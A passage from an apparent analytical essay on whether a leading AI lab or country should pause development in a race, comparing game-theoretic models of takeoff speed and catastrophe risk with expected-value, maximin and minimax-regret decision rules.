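Gan rounds the total to 8.3, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. A month's delay that removed 5 percent of cumulative hazard would be well worthwhile for the industry, but each lab would reject it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that in large enough markets, firms race to build human-level AI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

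### How fast the labs go

The hurdles determine how much computing power the labs put into capability research, and so how long the takeoff lasts. The table gives Gan's results for three labs. He reports no duration for the case where each lab counts all the danger it adds, so the 37-month figure comes from applying his formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
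|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | about 6% |

The common rule without a limit nearly halts capability research, giving it 0.06 percent of computing. The takeoff ends within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout, which makes it almost 3,000 times larger over 69 months. If computing grew more slowly, the takeoff would take much longer with the same share.

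An American rule could hardly last that long unless China accepted it too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. With a 12-month limit on the delay, the best common rule in Gan's model still leaves a 47 percent risk. This is probably the more useful figure for a government worried about being overtaken, although the model leaves out foreign rivals.

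The results also depend heavily on how decisive a head start is. If κ were half as large, labs would put 8 percent of their computing into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as large, they would go as fast as the model allows and the risk would be 81 percent. Adding a fourth lab has the same effect as doubling κ, while removing one lowers the risk to 53 percent. These figures for two and four labs assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each extra lab added its own danger, each might go slower as others joined, but total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

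Labs would offset part of the benefit of required safety research by speeding up. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on safety audits and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In his model, the labs would slow to the common pace by themselves if each published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each lab would share in full the danger its research raised. He acknowledges that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them.

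### Why the split depends on the order

The hurdle table's 7.5 percent for the contest includes some of the hazard externality, so comparing it with the 0.5 percent for the externality overstates how much more the contest matters. The lower chance of the prize sets a lab back only 2.5 percent for a month's delay. That figure becomes 7.5 because the lab counts only a third of the benefit to the industry.

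The same problem arises when Gan divides the added risk between the contest and the externality. Racing raises the risk from 6 to 75 percent, an increase of 69 percentage points. If he removes the contest first, the risk drops to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent. If he removes the externality first, the risk drops to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent.

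Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the effect of every private reason to hurry. Because the two forces multiply each other, none of these percentages is the correct one. A policymaker should probably pay more attention to how much each remedy would achieve alone. Making speed irrelevant to who wins would lower the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and making each lab count all the danger it adds would lower it to 33 percent.

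The contest matters less when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which he considers a cautious lower case. A racing lab's hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent.

### What one lab achieves by holding back alone

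A leader considering a pause usually cannot impose a common rule on its rivals. Gan therefore considers a case where one lab nearly halts, as the common rule would require, while the other two respond as they like. Those two slow down from 50 to 35 percent of computing, because with one competitor almost out of the race, each already has a better chance of the prize and less to gain by hurrying. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

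Very little of this fall in risk comes from the rivals' response. By Gan's formula, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if they had carried on at full speed. Milder restraint follows the same pattern. The risk falls to 68 percent if one lab cuts its capability research to 10 percent of its computing, and to 52 percent if all three do. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up from the common pace.

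This is less encouraging than the running example, where a 3-month pause lowers the risk from 20 to 14 percent as long as the leader stays ahead. The example counts only the danger from whichever lab is in front. In Gan's model, every lab adds danger throughout the takeoff, so the two that keep going still create most of it. The example is more accurate if the followers are far behind and their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. When several labs are within weeks of each other, it overstates how much a leader reduces the risk by pausing alone.

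### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's results describe a scenario built largely on other people's judgments. He took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters offered those numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. He also used their guess that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent to work out how productive safety research is. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity. It matters a great deal because, if safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only add exposure and even a common rule would not slow them down.

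Gan also infers the size of the contest rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, calculates that they would need a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month to do so, and sets κ so that the contest accounts for whatever part of that hurdle discounting and the externality don't explain. This method counts any other reason for a lab to hurry as part of the contest, such as a belief that the risk is much lower than 75 percent.

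That possibility is serious, because the model does not require a contest when the risk is low. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent, and no value of κ fits. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a fast takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but if the labs' own estimates are similar, they could be racing without caring much about the prize.

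The model also fails to fit when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is worth less. With a 9-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put 50 percent of their computing into capability research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible, so the labs would not settle at 50 percent. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, the labs race at the maximum of 95 percent. This gap matters because the forecasts he cites put the median length of the takeoff between 9 and 18 months. The fit also fails if safety research is much less productive than he assumes, or if almost 80 percent or more of the danger comes from having models in use.

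Some of the model's simplifications matter for a leader deciding whether to pause. Each lab picks one share of computing for capability research and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it cannot go fast early and slow down near the end, where most of the danger is. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, so a flexible rule could probably achieve more than Gan's common rule for the same delay. The racing labs are also level with each other and know it, so the model has no leader unsure of its lead.

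Gan leaves out the public, both the lives it could lose and the benefits it could gain from better AI. His common rule is therefore the best speed for the labs' owners, who might prefer to go faster or slower than the public would. The high values Jones puts on human life suggest the public would want more caution, but Bostrom's argument about people who are ill or old shows that it might not.

Even so, a lab that gains from being first and shares the harm from a catastrophe with others will turn down some delays that would be worthwhile for the labs as a group. The doubtful inputs affect only how many delays it turns down.

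### A second valuation for the running example

In the running example, the leader values its own safe victory at 100 and a rival's at 40, as a lab that thinks mainly about itself might. Suppose the leader also counts the harm a catastrophe would do to others, at five times its own stake, or 500 points. If those others do not care which lab wins, either lab's safe victory is worth an extra 500 points to the leader. Its own is then worth 600, the rival's is worth 540, and a catastrophe is still worth 0. Dividing by 6 restores the original scale and puts the rival's safe victory at 90, up from 40.

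So someone who cares little which lab wins would use a second-place value of about 90. This could be a citizen, a regulator or an unusually public-spirited lab. If a rival with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe overtakes the leader, the payoff is

(1 − 0.20) × 90 = 72,

compared with 32 for the self-interested lab. The payoffs for staying in front do not change.

| Leader's choice | Margin of 1 month (20%) | Margin of 4 months (40%) | Margin of 9 months (40%) |
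|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Pause of 3 months | 72 | 86 | 86 |
| Pause of 6 months | 72 | 72 | 90 |

Pausing for too long is now a much smaller mistake. A leader with a 1-month margin loses 8 points by pausing, while the self-interested lab would lose 48. A leader that races unnecessarily loses as much as before, at most 10 points.

The figure of 90 suits a race between American companies better than one between countries. If harm to others is 2,000 times the lab's own stake, as in the comparison based on Jones's figures, the value of second place is almost exactly 100. But this calculation assumes that the people who would suffer in a catastrophe do not mind who wins. Many Americans would mind if China won, so counting their interests raises the value of first place as well as the harm of a catastrophe.

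## Choosing by expected value

A leader that has worked out the payoffs of its options still needs a rule for choosing between them. Economists usually compare expected values. An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability.

In the running example, a leader that values a rival's safe victory at 40 gets 32 points from a 3-month pause if its margin is only 1 month, which has a 20 percent chance, and 86 points otherwise. The pause has an expected value of

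0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 86 = 75.2.

Continuing at full speed is worth 80 points regardless of the size of the lead, so this leader races. A leader that also counts the harm to others, and so values second place at 90, gets 72 instead of 32 when a rival overtakes it. For that leader the same pause is worth 83.2, more than the 80 from continuing at full speed, so it pauses.

| Leader's choice | Expected value if second place is worth 40 | Expected value if second place is worth 90 |
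|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80 | 80 |
| Pause of 3 months | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Pause of 6 months | 55.2 | 79.2 |

Both leaders hold the same beliefs about the margin and about how much safer a pause makes their work. They differ only in how bad they think it would be to come second.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a pause gains the leader g points if its lead holds and costs it l points if a rival overtakes it. If q is the chance of being overtaken, pausing beats racing when

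(1 − q) × g > q × l,

which is the same as

q < g / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of being overtaken at which pausing and racing are equally good. For the 3-month pause, g is 86 − 80 = 6. With second place at 40, l is 80 − 32 = 48, so the break-even probability is 6/54, or 11 percent. With second place at 90, l is 8, so the break-even probability is 6/14, or 43 percent. The leader thinks its chance of being overtaken is 20 percent. That is above 11 percent, so racing is better in the first case, and well below 43 percent, so pausing is better in the second.

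Under expected value, precautionary racing simply means that a large but unlikely loss outweighs a small but likely gain. If the leader that values second place at 40 pauses, it has an 80 percent chance of keeping its lead and gaining 6 points, and a 20 percent chance of being overtaken and losing 48. The expected gain is 4.8 points and the expected loss is 9.6, so racing comes out ahead.

Calling racing "precautionary" does not change this calculation. If the leader thought it had a 5 percent chance of being overtaken, it should pause even with second place valued at 40, and wanting to be careful about its lead would not justify racing.

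### How long the lead must be

The example allows for only three margins, but a leader could spread its belief over every possible margin with an exponential distribution. This distribution describes the wait for an event that, until it happens, is equally likely to happen in any month. If the average margin is m months, the chance of still leading after a pause of t months is e^(−t/m).

Suppose also that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe p at a steady rate σ, so that after t months the risk is p × e^(−σt). With p at 20 percent and σ at 0.119 a month, the risk is 14 percent after 3 months and just under 10 percent after 6, as in the running example. If first place is worth W and second place S, the expected value of the pause is

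e^(−t/m) × (1 − p × e^(−σt)) × W + (1 − e^(−t/m)) × (1 − p) × S.

To find out whether any pause is worthwhile, consider its first moments. Safety work earns the leader σpW points a month, which is 0.119 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.38. The chance that a rival overtakes it is 1/m a month, and this would cost it (1 − p)(W − S) points. Slowing at all therefore pays only when

m > (1 − p)(W − S) / (σpW).

The average margin must exceed about 20 months (48/2.38) if second place is valued at 40, and about 3.4 months (8/2.38) if it is valued at 90. A leader whose margin is too short cannot make up for it by pausing longer, because each further month of safety work reduces risk by less, and the leader has more to lose as its own work becomes safer.

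If the margin does pass the test, the best pause ends when another month's safety gain no longer covers the danger of being overtaken. Its length is

(1/σ) × ln[ pW(1 + σm) / (W − (1 − p)S) ].

| Average margin | Best pause if second place is worth 40 | Best pause if second place is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 months | none | none |
| 9 months | none | 3.3 months |
| 12 months | none | 4.6 months |
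| 24 months | 1.1 months | 8.5 months |

The shortest margin in the table is a rough figure for one American company racing another. Epoch AI's median stay at the top for a model was seven weeks, and an exponential distribution with that median has a mean of about 2.3 months. By this test, even a public-spirited lab with such a short lead should not slow down alone. But companies tend to lead for longer than any one of their models, so some may pass the test.

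Direct estimates of China's lag behind the United States go up to about nine months. That is plenty for a leader who cares little which country wins, but less than half of the 20 months needed by one who values second place at 40. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Only the top of that range reaches 20 months, and the best pause would then last about a month.

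These lags may understate the leader's margin, since a rival six months behind can need more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. In his main scenario, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

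Gan took the lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so his result explains how the margin could be twice the lag but does not show that it is. The ratio also depends on the follower's strength. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

### What the exponential distribution hides

The exponential distribution gives very short margins a high probability. In the running example, the average margin is 5.4 months and the chance that it is shorter than 3 months is 20 percent. With an exponential distribution that has the same average, that chance is 43 percent. If second place is valued at 90, the 3-month pause is then worth barely more than 80, compared with 83.2 in the example. The advantage of pausing nearly disappears, even though the average margin is the same.

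The exponential distribution is also memoryless. A leader that has paused for four months without losing first place would still expect the same average remaining lead as at the start. But a real lead shrinks during a pause. A company that starts nine months ahead and pauses for eight has one month left, and its risk of being overtaken is far greater in the next month than it was in the first. The exponential distribution therefore tends to overstate this risk at the start of a pause and understate it near the end.

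So the 20-month and 3.4-month requirements are best read as applying to a leader that knows little more than its average margin. A leader with good reason to think its margin is at least a month or two can justify a short pause even if it fails the test.

### Spending a known lead

A leader that knew its margin was exactly 5.4 months could pause for five, cut its risk to 11 percent and get 89 points. It would have no reason to race, whatever value it put on second place. A developer that keeps hurrying with a wide and known lead increases its margin of victory but not its chance of winning. If it wants to be first, it should use the lead to reduce risk.

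Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can see its rival's capabilities can do best by racing and then pausing. In one equilibrium of their model (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing only its own), the leading firm races until it is a chosen distance above what current safety work can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This equilibrium requires a high enough risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, both firms race.

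A leader could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe by using its lead to pause. In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If the rival also paused for 12 months, the risk would be 27 percent. But Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the loser's work stays dangerous, pausing achieves much less, and even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 79 percent.

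Anthropic would object that a leader loses something whenever its lead shrinks, even if it stays in front. The running example can include this loss. With a known margin of 9 months, a 3-month pause gains 6 points, so it is worthwhile as long as each month of lead is worth less than 2 points. Another 3 months would gain only 4 points, and would be worthwhile if a month of lead were worth less than about 1.3. A leader therefore has a reason to keep part of its lead, but to justify keeping all of it, each month would have to be worth more than 2 points.

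### Guessed probabilities

The most obvious objection to this method is that the leader has made up its probabilities. It has no long record of leaders that paused from which to estimate the chance of being overtaken, and estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary enormously.

The risk of catastrophe matters at least as much as the margin. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would cut a full-speed risk of 75 percent to 40 percent, and one of 25 percent to 10 percent. The same proportional cut in cumulative hazard would lower a 5 percent risk, the low end of the medians in surveys of AI researchers, to about 1.9 percent. If first place is worth 100 and the rival runs the full-speed risk, the break-even probabilities for a 12-month pause are as follows.

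| Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Break-even probability if second place is worth 40 | Break-even probability if second place is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 5% | 25% |

A leader that puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent should pause for a year even if it will probably lose first place, because first place is worth little at that risk. If the risk is 5 percent and second place is valued at 40, it should race unless it is almost certain of its lead. Two people with identical views about China could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

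The benefit of a pause is also a guess. In Gan's case where safety research teaches a lab nothing, the benefit would be negative, and a pause would not be justified however low the chance of being overtaken.

Still, a leader can often choose without a precise estimate of its chance of being overtaken, because it only needs to decide whether that chance is above or below the break-even probability. With second place at 90 in the running example, a leader that puts the chance anywhere between 10 and 40 percent should take the 3-month pause. Even if it refuses to name a probability, a leader that maximises expected value and races when the break-even probability is 11 percent is acting as if its chance of being overtaken were above 11 percent.

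This reply works less well when the person choosing the probability also profits from the answer. A lab that wants to race for commercial reasons only has to claim a 12 percent chance of being overtaken, and no outsider could show that the true figure is 10 percent. Some people therefore prefer rules that use no probabilities, although a biased decider can also skew the payoff estimates.

### Disagreement about second place

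The break-even probability rises from 11 to 43 percent when the value of second place rises from 40 to 90 points, so critics can fairly say that the answer depends on a value judgement. In the running example, a leader takes the 3-month pause only if it values second place above 70. If a temporary loss leaves the leader with 80 points and a lasting one with 10, second place is worth 70 when the chance of a lasting loss is one in seven. A leader that considers a lasting loss more likely than that should race.

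Many people who write about China would value second place far below 70. Anthropic describes a Chinese victory as an "authoritarian triumph". If second place were worth nothing, the break-even probability would fall to 7 percent and the average margin would have to exceed 33 months, longer than any of the estimates above.

Placing a low value on second place has consequences that a leader might not accept. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials will tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. In the example, a leader that values second place at 40 would prefer a victory with a 59 percent risk of catastrophe, which has an expected value of 41, to a rival's perfectly safe victory. Someone who finds this absurd should assign a higher value to second place.

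Fear of coming second can also be a reason to stop the race. An article in Lawfare argues that a nation would be foolish not to chase a huge prize if trying carried little risk, but that the calculation changes once the United States and China are roughly level, because either could lose. It favours a joint agreement to cancel the race. With the example's numbers, a country sure of winning expects 80 points. A country with an even chance expects 56, the average of 80 and 32, so it would do better under an agreement that preserved a status quo worth 60. The less second place is worth, the more attractive such an agreement becomes, provided both sides keep it.

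People who disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be can use expected value to check whether their disagreement affects the choice, though not to resolve it. In the example, the best choice is the same whether second place is worth 30 or 50, but it changes if second place is worth 80 rather than 60.

### Extreme outcomes

An outcome can also be so good or bad that it almost entirely determines the expected value. In the running example, a catastrophe scores 0, only 40 points below a rival's safe victory. Anyone who thinks human extinction is incomparably worse than losing a race would reject that scale.

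Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, the states are level and the rival is racing. At the lower setting for uncertainty about the technology, the model implies that a state should pause only if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the state is far enough ahead that it would lose only 10 percent of the time if both raced, that ratio drops to about one. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers it further.

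The running example behaves similarly. If first place is worth 100 and second place 40, the leader switches to a 3-month pause when a catastrophe is worth less than −100. At −10,000, the value of second place hardly matters, and the options rank by their total chance of catastrophe, which is 20 percent without a pause, 15.2 percent with a 3-month pause and 16 percent with a 6-month one. The 6-month pause is riskier than the 3-month one because it more often lets a rival that runs the full risk take the lead.

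An extreme value can also favor racing. If a catastrophe is still worth 0 but the rival's victory would be a permanent tyranny worth −10,000, racing has by far the highest expected value, because it is the only option under which the rival never wins. When both outcomes are extreme, only their ratio matters. The 3-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.8 percentage points and raises the chance of a safe rival victory by 16, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is more than about 3.3 times as bad as the tyranny, a ratio nobody knows how to measure.

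Extreme values are usually most troubling when they are attached to a tiny probability, because an unlikely outcome can then outweigh all the likely ones. The risk of catastrophe is not tiny in any of these calculations, so it would deserve a large weight even with modest values. The chance of a permanent tyranny may be tiny, since the rival must overtake the leader, avoid a catastrophe, want to dominate and be able to. Decision-makers should estimate that chance from those steps instead of treating every rival victory as a permanent tyranny. They can also count only people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley suggest governments do, which keeps the loss from a catastrophe very large but comparable with other losses.

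### Shorter pauses and partial slowdowns

The example exaggerates the case for racing by limiting the leader to pauses of 0, 3 or 6 months. If second place is worth 40 points, the leader could pause for one month without being overtaken, because its lead is at least that long. Its risk would fall from 20 to about 17.8 percent, making the pause worth 82.2 points, more than racing or either longer pause. If second place is worth 90 points, the best pause is four months, worth about 84.5.

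The one-month pause gains 2.2 points if the lead is at least a month and loses 48 if it is shorter, so the leader should pause only if it is more than about 95 percent sure of a one-month lead. A country leading by most of a year could probably be that sure, but most individual labs could not.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. Roussel and colleagues model only racing and pausing, but they expect that continuing development with more safety work would be best in a narrow range of cases. Gan calculates how much a leader could slow down before a rival passed it. A follower cannot pass the leader by copying it, so the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research.

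In his scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader could cut the share of its computing used for capability research from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent and stay ahead. If the leader cut that share to 0.5 percent and moved the extra computing to safety, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

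Such a deep cut is possible only because copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in the scenario, a figure Gan infers from the lag and the catch-up time. If China's own research contributes more than the scenario assumes, the leader has less room to slow down. A gentle slowdown also uses up part of the lead, leaving less time for a full pause in an emergency.

A leader can still win the race after pausing for longer than its lead. A lab's computing power keeps growing during a pause, so it progresses faster afterward than it did before. By Gan's equations, a 6-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays the end by only about 2.4 months. In one of his cases, the leader pauses for 36 months while the rival secretly advances and overtakes it, yet the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. The rival slows down once it is in front because it has nobody to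 copy. The running example therefore probably overstates how much a country with a large advantage in computing power would lose by pausing too long.

That loss would be greater if a rival could do lasting damage during a temporary lead. The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some rules make the leader's own work safer but raise the total danger if the rival keeps racing, because they slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff. The rival can then catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

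## Choosing by the worst case or the largest regret

To compare expected values, a leader must estimate its chance of being overtaken, and that estimate may be a guess or even an excuse. Some decision rules need no probabilities because they compare options by how badly each could turn out. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret looks at how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Both rules seem suited to a cautious leader, but in the running example they can lead to opposite choices.

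### When a leader might refuse to use probabilities

Decision theorists usually distinguish risk from uncertainty. As Bullock and Logan define the terms, a decider faces risk if it knows how probable each outcome is, as a casino does, and uncertainty if it knows only which outcomes are possible. A leader considering a pause mostly faces uncertainty.

A leader could guess the probabilities, but the result might look more reliable than it is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) criticizes economic models of climate change for this reason. He cites a claim that the results of one prominent model depend largely on its discount rate, which sets how much less future costs count than present ones. He also quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thought that cost-benefit analysis under such large uncertainties "would simply be self-deception". A leader's calculation has a similar weakness, because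 the answer can depend mostly on where between 5 and 75 percent it puts the risk of catastrophe.

This complaint applies more to the danger than to the margin. Test results have at least narrowed most estimates of China's lag to between four and nine months. Nobody has yet built the kind of system that the worst predictions describe, so no test can narrow the estimates of its danger in the same way.

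### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered the worst-case rule reasonable when a decider has no prior probabilities or does not know them. In his setting, an experimenter chooses a decision d without knowing the true state of the world F, and r(F, d) is the expected loss. The rule is to choose the d that minimises

the largest r(F, d) over all F.

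With payoffs instead of losses, the worst-case rule is to choose the option with the largest minimum payoff, hence the name maximin. In the running example, the options are the possible pause lengths and the unknown states are the possible margins.

A leader that does not pause gets 80 points whatever its margin. Either pause could let a rival overtake it, which would leave it with 32 points if second place is worth 40 and 72 if it is worth 90. A leader using maximin therefore races in both cases. It would race for any second-place value below 100, because being overtaken by a rival with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would leave it with less than 80.

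The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores likelihood. If the chance of a 1-month margin were one in ten thousand instead of 20 percent, a leader following maximin would still race, giving up an almost certain gain of 6 points. It would also race if a 3-month pause removed all danger from its own work, because maximin disregards every case in which the pause would help.

But a leader using maximin does not always race. In the example its margin is at least a month, so it can pause for one month without being overtaken and score about 82.2 points whatever its margin. This pause is uniformly better than racing in Wald's sense, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, so a leader following any sensible rule would not choose racing over it. If pauses could be any length, a leader using maximin would pause for exactly the shortest margin it could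 not rule out. Its decision would depend entirely on whether that margin was a month, a week or nothing.

Wald also interpreted his rule as a game in which Nature chooses the state and the experimenter chooses the decision. He admitted that Nature can hardly want to maximise the experimenter's losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. A rival fits the role of opponent a little better, because it may want to win and may hide its progress. But a catastrophe would harm both sides, so one side's loss in the race isn't always the other's gain.

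The rule also doesn't free the leader entirely from probabilities. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a decider following his rule chooses as if it were averaging over the least favourable probabilities. With second place at 90, a leader that turns down the 3-month pause acts as if its chance of being overtaken were at least 43 percent, the break-even probability, though it has not had to defend that figure.

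### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the regret rule in 1951, according to the encyclopedia article *Leonard Jimmie Savage*. The regret of an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state:

regret(a, s) = best payoff in state s − payoff of a in state s.

The leader finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The first three columns below give the regrets when second place is worth 90.

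| Leader's choice | Margin of 1 month | Margin of 4 months | Margin of 9 months | Largest regret, second place at 90 | Largest regret, second place at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause of 3 months | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| Pause of 6 months | 8 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 54 |

If second place is worth 40, the leader races, as it does under maximin. If second place is worth 90, it pauses for three months, because it would lose only 8 points by being overtaken but 10 by racing with a margin of 9 months.

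Unlike maximin, this rule counts a needless race as a mistake. In this example, it still favours racing more than expected value does. The leader takes the 3-month pause only if it values second place above 87.5, compared with 70 under expected value.

When a leader can only race or pause, its largest regret from racing is g, the gain from a pause that keeps the lead, and its largest regret from pausing is l, the loss if a rival takes over. To minimize its largest regret, the leader pauses when g is greater than l. A leader that maximizes expected value would do the same if it thought it had a 50 percent chance of being overtaken.

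Another weakness is that adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two. With second place at 90, suppose the leader can only race or pause for three months. Its largest regret is 6 if it races and 8 if it pauses, so it races. Adding the option of a 6-month pause raises the best payoff for a 9-month margin from 86 to 90, which raises the largest regret from racing to 10. The leader then prefers the 3-month pause, even though the 6-month pause is the worst of the three options.

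| Options considered | No pause | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause or 3 months | 6 | – | 8 | – | No pause |
| The same, plus 6 months | 10 | – | 8 | 14 | 3 months |
| The same, plus 1 month | 10 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 14 | 1 month |

When the leader also considers a 1-month pause, it chooses that and again ranks racing above the 3-month pause, even though the payoffs of those two options have not changed.

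A defender of the rule could reply that listing the 6-month pause shows how much safety the leader gives up by racing. It does, but the leader gives up the same safety whether or not that pause is listed. The person who writes the list of options can influence the choice, much as the person who picks the probabilities can influence an expected-value calculation.

Savage lost confidence in rules like these. In a later preface to *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who define probability by long-run frequency. He had come to think that carefully studying which decisions are defensible leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities, or each decision-maker's own degrees of belief.

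### Which uncertainty the leader takes at its worst

Under maximin, the leader raced because only the margin could turn out badly. But the leader also doesn't know how dangerous its work is. Suppose that racing carries a risk of catastrophe of either 10 or 50 percent, that a 3-month pause cuts that risk by three tenths, and that second place is worth 90.

In the worst case, a leader that races gets (1 − 0.5) × 100, or 50 points. If it pauses and stays ahead, its risk falls from 50 to 35 percent and it gets 65. If it pauses and is overtaken by a rival that runs the same 50 percent risk, the leader gets 0.5 × 90, or 45. A leader that chooses by the worst case for both unknowns would race, since racing gets it at least 50 points and pausing could get it only 45.

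Now suppose the rival would run a 30 percent risk, perhaps because it works more carefully or has adopted the leader's safety methods. Being overtaken is then worth 0.7 × 90, or 63, so the worst outcome of pausing is better than the worst outcome of racing. The leader pauses if it is sure that the rival's risk is below about 44 percent.

A leader can also take the worst case for one unknown and use its best estimate for the other.

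| What the leader takes at its worst | Racing | Pause of 3 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin only (risk of 20%) | 80 | 72 | Race |
| The danger only (20% chance of being overtaken) | 50 | 61 | Pause |
| Both, and the rival runs a 50% risk | 50 | 45 | Race |
| Both, but the rival runs a 30% risk | 50 | 63 | Pause |

A leader races if it is cautious about its lead and pauses if it is cautious about safety. Even if second place is worth 40 points, a leader that assumes the worst about the danger but not about its lead gets 56 points from pausing and 50 from racing. Anyone who defends racing as the cautious choice therefore has to explain why the leader should be pessimistic about its lead but not about its technology.

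Maximin gives no answer if the leader also refuses to use probabilities for a catastrophe. Each payoff in the running example is already an average over the chance of a catastrophe, which fits Wald's method, since his r is an expected loss within each state. Without those probabilities, the leader would have to list catastrophe as a possible outcome of every option, so every option would have a worst payoff of 0.

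The philosopher Lara Buchak uses an example with the same structure in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She supposes that drastic warming has a 5 percent chance under unrestricted industry and a 1 percent chance under strict emissions limits, and that it is worth −10,000 to future people under either policy. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome has no reason to prefer the strict limits, even though they make that outcome five times less likely. A leader could break such a tie by choosing the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, but it would then need to estimate that chance.

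### Assuming that an unseen rival is level

In an online forum discussion of AI races, a commenter asked how a leader could feel free to spend time on safety if secrecy kept it from knowing it was ahead. The commenter argued that a leader without information should make the conservative assumption that the other side is at least as far along, do as little safety work as it can justify, and consider dramatic action outside the race. Governments have often reasoned similarly about an enemy's weapons.

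This argument has force, because a leader that wrongly believes it is safely ahead could lose first place, but its strength depends on the value of second place. Suppose the rival is level, so that a leader that races has about an even chance of winning and one that pauses loses first place. If second place is worth 40 points, the leader gets 56 from racing, the average of 80 and 32, and 32 from pausing. If second place is worth 90, it gets 76 from racing and 72 from pausing. Assuming the rival is level therefore makes a strong case for racing when second place is worth 40. When it is worth 90, racing on that assumption gains the leader only 4 points if the assumption is true and could lose it 10 if it is false.

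"At least as far along" also includes rivals that are further ahead. If a rival were too far ahead to catch, the supposed leader would come second whether it raced or paused, so an exactly level rival is not the worst possibility. Such a rival is close to the case in which the leader's speed makes the most difference, so a leader that assumes a level rival has already assumed much of the reason for racing.

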